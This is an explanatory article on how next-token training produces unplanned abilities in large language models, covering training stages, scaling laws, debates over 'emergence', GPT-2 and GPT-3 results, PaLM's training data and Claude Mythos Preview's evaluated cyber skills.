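# Emergent capabilities in large language models: how next-token training produces unplanned abilities and what chat training does with them

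## What are base models, chat models and emergent capabilities?

Emergent capabilities are abilities that a large language model has even though nobody designed them or specifically trained the model to have them. A large language model is a neural network, which is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Developers first train it only to predict how a piece of text continues. The result is a *base model*. Networks trained this way turned out to be able to translate, add numbers and write programs. Companies then train the base model further to answer users, which produces a *chat model*, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude. Researchers disagree about how much of a chat model's skill comes from predicting text and how much comes from the later training.

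### Tokens and the next-token loss

Language models process text as tokens, which are often whole words but sometimes parts of words or single characters. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers outside the field, says a model's vocabulary usually contains 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. The common method for choosing them, byte-pair encoding, starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the neighbouring pair that occurs most often, so frequent words become one token and rare words become several. Until recently, models miscounted the letter r in "strawberry", which Barolo attributes to the model receiving the word as a few chunks rather than ten letters.

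A language model takes a sequence of tokens and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To generate text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again on the longer sequence.

Training compares the probabilities with real text. The *next-token loss* is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. For a text of T tokens x₁ to x_T:

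L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(xₜ | all tokens before xₜ)

Suppose a text begins "The sky" and continues with three tokens, "is", "blue" and a full stop, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 as it predicted each in turn. The penalties are −ln 0.5 = 0.69, −ln 0.25 = 1.39 and −ln 0.8 = 0.22, and the loss is their average, 0.77. If the model had given "blue" a probability of 0.5, the loss would have been 0.54. If it had given "blue" only 0.01, the penalty for that token would have been 4.61, because the logarithm makes the penalty large when a token the model treated as nearly impossible appears.

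For each batch of text, the training procedure calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce the loss, then adjusts all the weights a little in that direction. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, stresses that programmers specify little else. The weights start as random numbers, and the model picks up facts (apples grow on trees) and rules (the verb "bring" takes an object) during training, without anyone entering them.

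### The transformer in outline

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward block. Attention updates the vector at each position with information from the vectors at earlier positions, in proportions that depend on their contents. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own weights. The feed-forward block is a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately. In Barolo's example, the word "bank" enters with the same vector in every sentence but leaves the upper layers with different vectors in sentences about a river and a deposit. The model computes the probabilities for the next token from the final layer's vector at the last position. The largest version of GPT-3, the OpenAI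 model that Brown, Mann and colleagues described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), has 175 billion parameters in 96 layers, with 96 attention heads per layer and vectors of 12,288 numbers.

### The stages of training

*Pre-training* on raw text comes first. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, and Barolo reports that modern models train on trillions, most of them from the web. The training signal is dense and needs no human labelling, because each token in a document is the correct prediction given the tokens before it.

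*Instruction tuning*, also called supervised fine-tuning or SFT, trains a model on example instructions paired with good responses. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as training on expert-written pairs with the standard language-modelling objective. The loss is therefore the same as above, and the model still gets a target at every token, but the targets now come from good responses to requests instead of arbitrary web pages.

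In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, and training raises the probability of those that earn a high reward. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the reward comes from a second network, the reward model, which developers fit to people's choices between pairs of responses. The reward model scores each response as a whole, estimating how much people would like it rather than whether it is true. Some developers instead use direct preference optimisation, which trains the model directly on the pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a reward model.

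*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) puts a program in the place of the reward model. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives the usual checks: matching the final answer in mathematics, and executing the code in programming. *Hybrid-LoRA* (2026) states the goal formally. Let x be a problem from the training set, y an output that the model with weights θ samples for it, and r(x, y) the verifier's reward. Training then looks for

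max over θ of E[r(x, y)],

that is, the weights with the highest average reward. The signal is usually one number at the end of a long output, which records success or failure but not where a failed attempt went wrong. If a model samples eight solutions to an algebra problem and two reach the right answer, training makes the steps in those two more probable. If all eight fail, a plain right-or-wrong reward offers nothing to reinforce. This makes the starting point important, and developers usually begin RLVR from a model that has already had instruction tuning.

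Many tasks have no answer key. For these, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a newer kind of reward. A language model grades the response against a list of explicit criteria, and the training program combines the grades into one score. The drawback is that the training then depends entirely on the quality of the grader.

Real pipelines have more steps than this. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented family of models, divides base-model training into pre-training, "midtraining" and an extension to longer texts. Both its reasoning model and its ordinary chat model then go through supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, in that order. The project also ran reinforcement learning straight from the base model, so the order is conventional rather than necessary. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book, Verma (2026) summarizes the later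 stages by saying that supervised fine-tuning teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and RLVR teaches judgment. This is a handy way to remember the signals, but it is much less clear that RLVR "teaches" anything, because it can only reward solutions that the model could already produce occasionally.

### One question, two models

If somebody types only "What is the capital of Australia?", a chat model will normally reply that it is Canberra. A base model may well continue with "What is the capital of New Zealand?" and "What is the capital of Canada?", because such questions often appear in quizzes on the web. It might also continue with the rest of a forum post, or with the answer. All of these are reasonable predictions, and the base model has not been trained to favour the helpful one.

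The base model may still contain the fact. If the user types two questions about other capitals with their answers, and then the question about Australia, the most likely next token is the beginning of "Canberra". This is an example of a *latent ability*, one that appears under some prompt, with repeated sampling or after light training, but not by default. Bringing out such an ability is called *elicitation*.

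Brown and colleagues measured how the prompt affects accuracy on LAMBADA, a test that asks for the last word of a passage. The passage alone doesn't indicate that the answer must be a single word that ends the sentence, so a base model also assigns probability to other sensible continuations. GPT-3 got 76.2% right with no examples in the prompt. The same weights got 86.4% right when the prompt presented the task as filling in a blank and included solved examples. The smallest model in the series did almost 20% worse with the examples than without them, so this prompt helped only models that were large enough.

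*In-context learning* is picking up a task from examples or instructions in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. Brown and colleagues call it few-shot with several examples (typically 10 to 100 for GPT-3), one-shot with a single example, and zero-shot with only an instruction. They deliberately left open whether a model learns a new task on the spot or recognises one from training. Researchers now know part of the mechanism, including induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text.

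### Scaling laws

A scaling law is an empirical formula for how the loss falls as developers add compute (the arithmetic operations spent on training), parameters and data. In its simplest form the loss is a power law in compute C:

L = a / C^b

Here a and b are constants that researchers fit to a series of training runs. If b is 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 0.89, and the next factor of ten multiplies it by 0.89 again. The returns are small but they keep coming. A fuller version separates the number of parameters N from the number of training tokens D:

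L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and the data grow. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the compute required depends on both model size and the amount of data. GPT-3 took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations to train.

The GPT-3 project was partly a test of such a scaling law. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and found that the power law from earlier work held over a further hundredfold increase in compute, with only small deviations. A scaling law can forecast a model's loss before the model is trained, but that loss is an average over all tokens in all kinds of text, so the forecast doesn't cover specific abilities such as arithmetic or French. CSET notes that models tend to improve at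 many tasks as the loss falls, though scores on individual tasks change far less evenly.

### Three senses of "emergent"

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, traces the word "emergence" to the writer George Henry Lewes in 1877 and credits its wide recognition to the physicist Philip Anderson. Writers on language models now use the word in three ways, and much of the argument about emergence comes from switching between these meanings.

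In the broadest sense, an emergent ability is one that nobody designed. By CSET's definition, every ability of the finished network is emergent, because programmers design only the network's structure and the training algorithm. A more useful definition counts only abilities that nobody specifically trained for, so the same skill can be emergent in one model and not in another. Arithmetic in GPT-3 qualifies, but skill at competition mathematics in a model trained with RLVR on competition problems does not, or not wholly.

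In a 2022 survey, Wei and colleagues popularized the sense of "emergent" as appearing suddenly with scale. In this sense, an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it.

The physicist's sense of "emergent" goes back to Anderson's *More Is Different* (1972). Anderson accepted that all ordinary matter obeys a few simple laws, but denied that anyone could therefore reconstruct the world from them, because "at each level of complexity entirely new properties appear". His best example is superconductivity, the flow of current without resistance in some cold materials. Physicists knew all the fundamental laws needed to explain it for thirty years before anyone did. Superconductivity is a property of very many particles together, and explaining it requires new concepts.

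Anderson's examples include sharp transitions, such as the formation of a crystal, which may be why people associate emergence with suddenness, but his point does not depend on it. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) follow complexity science in defining emergence as the appearance of a new and shorter description that still predicts the system. Their main example is fluid dynamics, which predicts a flow from bulk quantities such as mass and pressure and ignores individual molecules. Emergence in this sense does not have to be abrupt. They find that most talk of emergence in language models has little to do with this technical concept, and they would reserve the word for cases where good performance goes together with new, compressed representations inside the network.

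Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues the opposite, that these networks show genuine emergence like that found in physics and biology. He points out that an ability such as recognising cats is spread over the whole network, not held in a single neuron, and that changing one initial weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ can alter a training run as much as a new random start. Both observations show that the abilities are hard to derive from the parts, but they do not yet show that a shorter description exists, as Krakauer and colleagues require. Only evidence from inside the networks could show that.

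Here, *emergent capability* means an ability nobody designed or specifically trained for, however it arrived. *Sudden emergence* is the narrower claim that such an ability appears abruptly as models get larger. The GPT-3 models are long outdated, but they show the difference well. Brown and colleagues gave all eight models the same tasks, with solved examples in the prompt. They scored English-to-German translation with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

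| Parameters | English to German (BLEU) | Two-digit addition (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 350 million | 12.3 | 4.1 |
| 760 million | 15.4 | 3.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 17.1 | 4.5 |
| 2.7 billion | 20.9 | 8.9 |
| 6.7 billion | 23.0 | 11.9 |
| 13 billion | 26.6 | 55.5 |
| 175 billion | 29.7 | 100 |

Translation is an emergent capability of these models because nobody designed them to translate. They were trained only to predict the next token, on text that was 93% English by word count, with other languages mixed in as they occur on the web. The translation score rises from each model to the next, so the ability did not emerge suddenly. Extending the trend from the first seven models would have predicted a good score for the eighth, somewhat higher than its actual score. Addition was not designed in either, but its score stays below 12% for six models and then jumps to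 55.5%. An addition answer counts only if the whole number is right, and whether the jump reflects a change in the models or this scoring method is disputed.

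## Which abilities appeared without being designed for?

GPT-3's ability to translate and add had a weaker forerunner in GPT-2, which OpenAI described in 2019. Researchers found the best-known emergent capabilities in much the same way, by giving a trained model a task that nobody had set it in training and scoring the output. The common summary of such results, "nobody trained it for this", is usually right about the developers' intentions, but the training text often contained a great many examples of the skill.

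### GPT-2: translation and summaries

Before they ran their tests, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) expected a language model to learn tasks it was not designed for. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, they pointed out that web pages are full of people doing tasks, such as translating a phrase or answering a question. They speculated that a large enough model would begin to learn these tasks because this would help it predict the text. They did not choose the tasks or mark any examples of them in the data.

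The GPT-2 models were trained on text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and other users had upvoted, about 8 million documents or 40 gigabytes in total. The largest model had 1.5 billion parameters.

"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners" tested GPT-2 on translation with a prompt containing several English sentences, each followed by an equals sign and its French translation, then a new English sentence and another equals sign. GPT-2 scored 5 BLEU into French, slightly worse than replacing each word from a bilingual word list. From French into English it scored 11.5, better than several systems built to translate without paired texts but below the best of them, which scored 33.5.

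These scores were poor, but they surprised Radford and colleagues, who had deliberately removed non-English pages from the data. They ran a language detector on the remaining text and found only 10 megabytes of French, about 500 times less than earlier projects had used. Some of that French appeared in English articles with a translation beside it. One news story quoted a Canadian politician in French and then gave the English after "which translates as".

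To get summaries from GPT-2, researchers added "TL;DR:" to the end of news articles. The abbreviation stands for "too long; didn't read", and people on the web often put it before a short summary. The researchers kept the first three sentences GPT-2 wrote and scored them with ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. The average score was 21.4, compared with 21.0 for three sentences picked at random from the article. Without "TL;DR:", the score fell to 15.0, so the hint pushed the output towards a summary. The summaries were still not good, and they often got details wrong, such as how many cars were in a crash.

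GPT-2 did better at answering questions about a passage. It matched or beat three of four baseline systems that had trained on more than 127,000 question-and-answer pairs, without training on any of those pairs itself. Radford and colleagues noticed that it often used shortcuts, such as answering a "who" question with any name from the passage. GPT-2 showed the beginnings of a skill on most of these tasks, but the researchers said its performance was far from usable.

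GPT-3 was over a hundred times larger than GPT-2. Brown and colleagues gave it example translations in the prompt and measured 32.6 BLEU from English into French and 39.2 from French into English. Size doesn't explain all of this improvement, because this time OpenAI had left other languages in the training data.

### GPT-3: arithmetic and invented puzzles

Brown and colleagues wrote ten arithmetic tests of 2,000 random problems each. With solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got 80.2% of three-digit additions and 94.2% of three-digit subtractions right. It solved about a quarter of the four-digit problems and a tenth of the five-digit ones. It got 29.2% of two-digit multiplications right.

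The model probably hadn't memorised the answers. There are a million ordered pairs of numbers below 1,000, so it would have needed a very large table. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their three-digit test problems, written with either a plus or minus sign or the word for it, and found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. They also found that when the model was wrong, it had often failed to carry a 1, which is a mistake in calculation rather than recall.

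The search makes it unlikely that GPT-3 simply memorised the answers, although it could have missed sums in tables or word problems. GPT-3 still may not have learned addition in general. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, reports that accuracy on arithmetic is highly correlated with how often the numbers in the problem occur in text. A general method for adding would work equally well on rare and common numbers. The survey also attributes some of the trouble with long numbers to tokenization, which splits them unpredictably.

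*Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition* (2023) concludes that GPT-3 did not effectively learn arithmetic, because its ability does not extend to numbers of arbitrary length. In the same study, a version of GPT-2 trained on arithmetic problems with the numbers broken into parts learned to add and subtract, though not to multiply. The limit on addition was therefore not built into this kind of network. GPT-3 seems to have learned more than a table of answers but less than the full method.

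Brown and colleagues also discovered that GPT-3 could pick up a lot from the prompt alone. They invented word puzzles that were unlikely to appear in any training text, and tried them on 10,000 common words. In one puzzle they put a random space or punctuation mark between the letters of a word, and the model had to restore the word. GPT-3 solved 8% of these with only a description of the task, 45% with one solved example, and 67% with a hundred. On anagrams that kept the first two and last two letters in place, accuracy rose from 9% to 26% and then to about 40%. GPT-3 could almost never restore a word spelled backwards, however many examples it had.

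Brown and colleagues concluded that the model appeared to learn these puzzles on the spot, but they couldn't rule out that its training data contained similar ones.

### "Let's think step by step"

By 2022, researchers knew that large models solved more reasoning problems if the examples in the prompt included worked solutions and not just answers, a method called chain-of-thought prompting. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) found that the examples weren't needed. They put "Let's think step by step" after the question and let the model write. Then they fed the question and the model's text back in, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is", to get the final answer.

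The main tests used text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. MultiArith and GSM8K are sets of school-level word problems that take several steps to solve.

| Prompt | MultiArith (% correct) | GSM8K (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| Eight examples with answers only | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 78.7 | 40.7 |
| Eight examples with worked solutions | 93.0 | 48.7 |

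Adding one sentence to the prompt raised accuracy far more than adding eight ordinary examples. Kojima and colleagues tried 16 phrases on MultiArith to see whether the wording mattered. "First," scored 77.3% and "Let's think" scored 57.5%. "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8% and "Abrakadabra!" scored 15.5%, both close to the model's score with no phrase. A phrase helped only if it got the model to write out its working.

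Some of the other gains from the step-by-step prompt need more caution. On a puzzle about whether a coin is still heads up after several people may have flipped it, the prompt raised accuracy from 12.8% to 91.4%. But 12.8% is far worse than guessing, and changing the phrase used to extract the answer raised the starting score to 53.8%, so much of the apparent jump came from answer format. The same change hardly affected the two mathematics tests. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the step-by-step prompt lowered the score slightly. It also did little for small models, though researchers dispute whether such abilities have a size threshold.

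Because text-davinci-002 had been through instruction tuning, we can't tell from its scores alone what next-token training produces. Kojima and colleagues also tested PaLM, a Google base model with 540 billion parameters. Adding the sentence to the prompt raised its score from 25.5% to 66.1% on MultiArith and from 12.5% to 43.0% on GSM8K. The original GPT-3 improved as well. These base models already had the ability, and a prompt was enough to bring it out.

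Step-by-step reasoning may not have been new to the models, since the web has plenty of worked solutions. Kojima and colleagues acknowledged that too little was public about the training data, but argued that gains across several models and many kinds of task made memorisation unlikely. Developers have since trained models to reason in writing, so the ability is no longer wholly emergent in current reasoning models.

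### Searching PaLM's training text for translations

*Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023) directly checked PaLM's training text of 780 billion tokens for translations. A program first labelled the language of each token to find passages that contained both English and one of 44 other languages. A neural network then turned each sentence in those passages into a vector, and the researchers counted an English and a foreign sentence as a translation pair if their vectors were close enough.

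Briakou and colleagues found more than 30 million translation pairs, with at least thousands for every language they studied. Only 0.34% of the passages contained one, but the dataset was very large. The pairs were also good. An ordinary translation system trained from scratch on 3.3 million of the French–English pairs scored 37.3 BLEU, compared with 38.1 for the same number of pairs from a standard research dataset.

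The search also produced better prompts. Researchers usually asked for a French translation with the label "French:", but many web pages used "Français:". With labels in the target language, PaLM's translations out of English improved by an average of 14 points on chrF, a 100-point measure of overlap in short strings of characters, mostly because PaLM wrote in the right language 97% of the time, up from 69%. When the prompt contained five examples, the choice of label made no difference. Earlier tests without examples had underestimated PaLM's existing ability to translate.

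Finding translations in the data doesn't prove that PaLM learned to translate from them. To test this, Briakou and colleagues trained smaller models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on different selections of the text. They first swapped the passages containing translation pairs for other bilingual passages. In further runs they removed all bilingual text, and then everything that wasn't English. The table gives BLEU scores for translation into English, averaged over French, German, Spanish and Italian, with no examples in the prompt.

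| Training text | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| Without translation pairs | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| Without any bilingual text | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| English only | 1.1 | 17.3 |

The translation passages were only 0.5% of the training examples, yet the smaller model lost more than half of its score when trained without them. The larger model lost less than 2 points, or 3 points (from 30.4 to 27.4) with five examples in the prompt. So translation pairs help, but the larger model seems better able to compensate by learning from other text, perhaps by using words and names that languages share. Briakou and colleagues found that the larger English-only model could translate only from languages in the Latin alphabet.

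These numbers probably understate the effect of the pairs, because the filters missed some foreign text. They also may not apply to PaLM itself, which was more than sixty times larger than the 8-billion-parameter model and which nobody retrained without the translations.

The study distinguishes between the claim that nobody planned a skill and the claim that the training data had no examples of it. PaLM's translation ability counts as emergent because nobody planned it, but its training data included millions of translations. GPT-3's training data contained few of the sums in its test, though it surely contained other examples of addition. The word puzzles are the tasks most likely to have been entirely absent from the data, but Brown and colleagues could not be certain that they were. Most developers don't publish their training text, so outsiders can seldom test a claim that a skill was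 absent from it.

### Claude Mythos Preview

The same difficulty arises with a much more capable model. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected partners, largely because it was so good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Anthropic says it did not explicitly train the model for these skills, and attributes them to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a news report from DeepLearning.AI, goes further than Anthropic did and says the company did not train the model on security-related tasks. A model can learn a lot about security from bug reports and software fixes, even if no developer sets out to teach it.

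The claim is Anthropic's own, and outsiders can't search the model's proprietary training data as Briakou and colleagues searched PaLM's. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the data included public web text, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. After pre-training came "substantial post-training and fine-tuning", so Mythos Preview's security skills can't show what next-token training produces alone. If Anthropic's account is right, they are a by-product of training in related skills, above all programming, whereas GPT-2 began to translate without training in any particular task.

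Outside testers confirmed the skills. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports a 73% success rate on expert-level security exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. In these tests the model had explicit instructions and network access, and the simulated network had no active defenders, so the institute couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

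A month later, the institute tested a newer version, which finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

The size of this step depends on the skill measured. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks, mostly of how well a model can exploit weaknesses. The Mythos version that Anthropic gave to partners was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. An earlier internal version was close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Epoch AI thinks confusion between the two versions explains some of the disagreement about Mythos. The institute's April results appear to come from the earlier version.

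The evidence is weaker for the ability to find vulnerabilities. Serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 organisations rose to 262% above their 2025 average in May 2026. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for finding them, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding vulnerabilities, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

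Security skill was already improving before April 2026. The AI Security Institute had been measuring it in successive models since 2023, and Mythos Preview was a large advance on that trend. This is compatible with Anthropic's claim, since a skill can grow for years without anyone training for it directly.

Anthropic had early signs during training that the model would be strong in general, but it says it saw the leap in security skills in testing. People also discovered translation, arithmetic and step-by-step reasoning by testing trained models, sometimes long after training. Kojima and colleagues got their step-by-step reasoning results from the original GPT-3 about two years after OpenAI described it. A low score on a model's first tests is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks an ability, because a different prompt may still reveal it.

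## Why does predicting the next token reward high-level skills?

Radford and colleagues expected GPT-2 to learn tasks such as translation because being able to do them helps a model predict text. The argument behind this has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Some tokens are the product of a task, such as adding two numbers, and only a system that can do the task can predict them well.
2. Training lowers the loss wherever it can.
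3. Training therefore favours learning the task.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the best-known example in a March 2023 talk quoted in *Can LLMs Reason by Predicting the Next Word?*. A detective novel has a complicated plot and many characters. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and announces the name of the murderer. Sutskever argued that predicting the next word, the murderer's name, takes a fair amount of reasoning about the characters and their intentions.

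Suppose the novel has five suspects and the next token must be one of their names. A model that can't tell which suspect is guilty can give each name a probability of 0.2, for a loss of 1.61 nats on that token. (Loss is measured in nats when it is calculated with the natural logarithm.) If a model works out the culprit and gives that name a probability of 0.9, its loss is only 0.11 nats.

The first premise is too strong. A model might name the murderer because its training text included reviews of the novel, or because the first person the police arrest in such books is rarely guilty. Shortcuts like these also lower the loss, and they may be much easier to learn. But the argument still works with a weaker premise, that the real skill predicts unfamiliar text better than the shortcuts do. Learning the skill would then lower the loss further, even after the model has learned the shortcuts.

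Sutskever himself made a bolder claim in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, excerpted on the blog New Savanna (2024). He said that predicting the next token well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He also rejected the idea that a system trained to predict human writing can never surpass humans. He suggested that a good enough model could extrapolate what a person of great insight would do, even if no such person exists. Both claims are about a very good predictor and don't address how close training comes to producing one.

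### What a rare skill is worth

Suppose that one token in every 1,000 is the answer to a sum, and that the answers are single tokens from 0 to 999. A model that can't add might give the right answer a probability of 0.001. If it learns to add and raises this to 0.9, it saves

ln(0.9 / 0.001) = 6.8 nats

on each answer. Averaged over all 1,000 tokens, the saving is only about 0.007. If the model's loss was 2 nats before, it is now 1.993. Making every token in the text 0.7% more probable would have lowered it by the same amount.

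Researchers who watch only the total loss would therefore barely notice a model learning to add, and two models with nearly the same loss can differ in whether they can do it. But a trillion tokens of such text would contain a billion sums, and each time the model predicts an answer badly, training adjusts it slightly towards the correct one.

The logarithm also rewards partial progress, so the model can learn addition in stages. If it learns only the answer's hundreds digit, it can spread its probability over 100 numbers instead of 1,000. The right answer then gets a probability of 0.01, which lowers the loss by 2.3 nats. Learning the tens digit as well lowers it by another 2.3.

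### Prediction as compression

The next-token loss also measures how far a model can compress text. Claude Shannon showed in 1948 that the best possible code uses about −log₂ p bits for a message of probability p, so likely messages get short codes. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains how to reach this limit with a language model and arithmetic coding.

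The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among all possible first tokens, in proportion to the probabilities the model gives them. It keeps the part that belongs to the actual token, divides that part among the possible second tokens, and so on. At the end it writes a binary number inside the remaining interval. A narrower interval needs more digits. In the earlier example, the model gave the three tokens after "The sky" probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The final interval has a width of 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.1, so the code needs −log₂ 0.1 ≈ 3.3 bits, plus one or two for rounding. Anyone with the same model can repeat the divisions and recover the text exactly.

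The total loss, converted from nats to bits, is therefore the length of the compressed file, so training a model to predict the next token is the same as training it to produce the shortest file. A compressor that can't add needs about 10 bits to encode each answer between 0 and 999, while one that assigns the right answer a probability of 0.9 needs about 0.15 bits. For a million sums, the first needs about 10 million bits and the second roughly 150,000.

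Delétang and colleagues describe an ideal predictor, the Solomonoff predictor, which averages the predictions of every possible program and gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ). Its code for any text is at most ℓ bits longer than the code any ℓ-bit program would produce. If a 10,000-bit program predicts a text well because it can add, then not knowing that program in advance adds at most 10,000 bits to the ideal predictor's code, however long the text is. No computer can run this predictor, and nobody has proved anything similar for transformers.

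Delétang and colleagues tested how well models compress a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches and recorded speech. Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, was trained only on text. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original.

| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip (general purpose) | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
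| PNG (for images) | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC (for audio) | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| Transformer with 3.2 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |

The abstract gives even lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech, but it beats PNG and FLAC by either set of figures. Chinchilla's training text included Wikipedia, so its image and speech scores are better evidence than its Wikipedia score that training on text produced something general. Delétang and colleagues attribute these scores to in-context learning, since Chinchilla compressed better the further it got into each sample. The small transformer, trained only on Wikipedia, more than doubled the size of the other files.

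These percentages leave out the size of the model. Chinchilla's weights take up 140 gigabytes, and if they count as part of the compressed file, that file is about 14,000% of the original's size. Compression also doesn't prove understanding, because the equivalence between prediction and compression holds for every compressor. Delétang and colleagues also turned gzip into a predictor, and it produced very noisy images. The equivalence implies that training rewards a model for finding any regularity in the text, but we have to examine the particular model to learn which ones it found.

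### Keeping track of hidden states

In the same 2023 talk (edited transcript in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, 2023), Sutskever called text "a projection of the world" and said that a network that compresses text really well learns some representation of the process that produced it. Shai, Marzen and colleagues tested a precise version of this idea in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), using hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes that move between hidden states and emit a token at each move. A predictor receives only the tokens, so the best it can do is keep a probability for each hidden state and update these probabilities, together called its belief state, after every token.

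Write the belief state as a row of probabilities η. For each token x, let T⁽ˣ⁾ be the table of probabilities of emitting x while moving from one given state to another. After the predictor sees x, the new belief state is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where **1** is a column of ones, so that the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one. This is Bayes' rule.

One of their examples is a sequence that repeats a 0, a 1 and a new random digit, either 0 or 1. Suppose a predictor starts at an unknown point in the cycle. After either "01" or "10", the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But "01" can only mean that the random digit comes next, so the token after that must be 0. After "10", the predictor can't tell where it is in the cycle, and the token after next is 0 only a quarter of the time. A predictor that treated the two cases alike would predict the next token just as well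 but do worse on the one after. Training on single tokens can therefore reward a predictor for keeping information about the more distant future.

This has been proved for networks that carry all their information forward in one fixed-size state. A transformer can look back at earlier tokens and recompute what it needs, so Shai and colleagues had to test whether it keeps the information. They trained a small transformer on a process with three hidden states, whose ideal belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. They then fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in the network's final internal vector to the ideal probabilities, and the same fractal appeared. It had formed gradually during training. The fitting method alone could not have produced it, because a map fitted on 20% of the data also worked on the other 80%, and the pattern collapsed when they shuffled which belief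 state went with which input.

Their second process emits two random digits and then a third that depends on whether the first two differ. Many distinct belief states in this process give the same probabilities for the next token. Distances between the network's internal vectors closely matched distances between the ideal belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match). They matched differences in next-token probabilities much less well (R² = 0.31), so the network had kept more information than it needed to predict the next token.

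These results come from tiny systems, with three to five hidden states and a vocabulary of two or three tokens. Shai and colleagues also didn't test whether the network uses the belief states to update. A follow-up, *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), found that the circuits depart from Bayes' rule in predictable ways, because the rule processes tokens one at a time and attention processes them in parallel. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) argues that artificial sequences can't show whether models do this with natural language. The evidence that models trained on game moves represent board positions comes from a slightly more realistic case.

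### Can text alone teach meaning?

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known argument that a model trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning. Form is what can be observed, such as marks on a page, and meaning is the link between form and something outside language, such as what a speaker intends. They imagined two people on separate islands who send each other messages by underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which replies usually follow which messages, and starts to answer in place of one of them. It can manage small talk, but when the other person is attacked by a bear and asks how to fight it off with sticks, the octopus can't help because it has never connected the words with bears or sticks.

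Bender and Koller's claim is mainly about meaning, while the incentive argument is about skill. A model could predict the answers to sums without understanding numbers in their sense. But they also drew a conclusion about skill, reporting in an appendix that GPT-2 couldn't complete "Three plus five equals" and arguing that no pure language model could solve the problem. GPT-3, which OpenAI described the same year, solved most three-digit additions.

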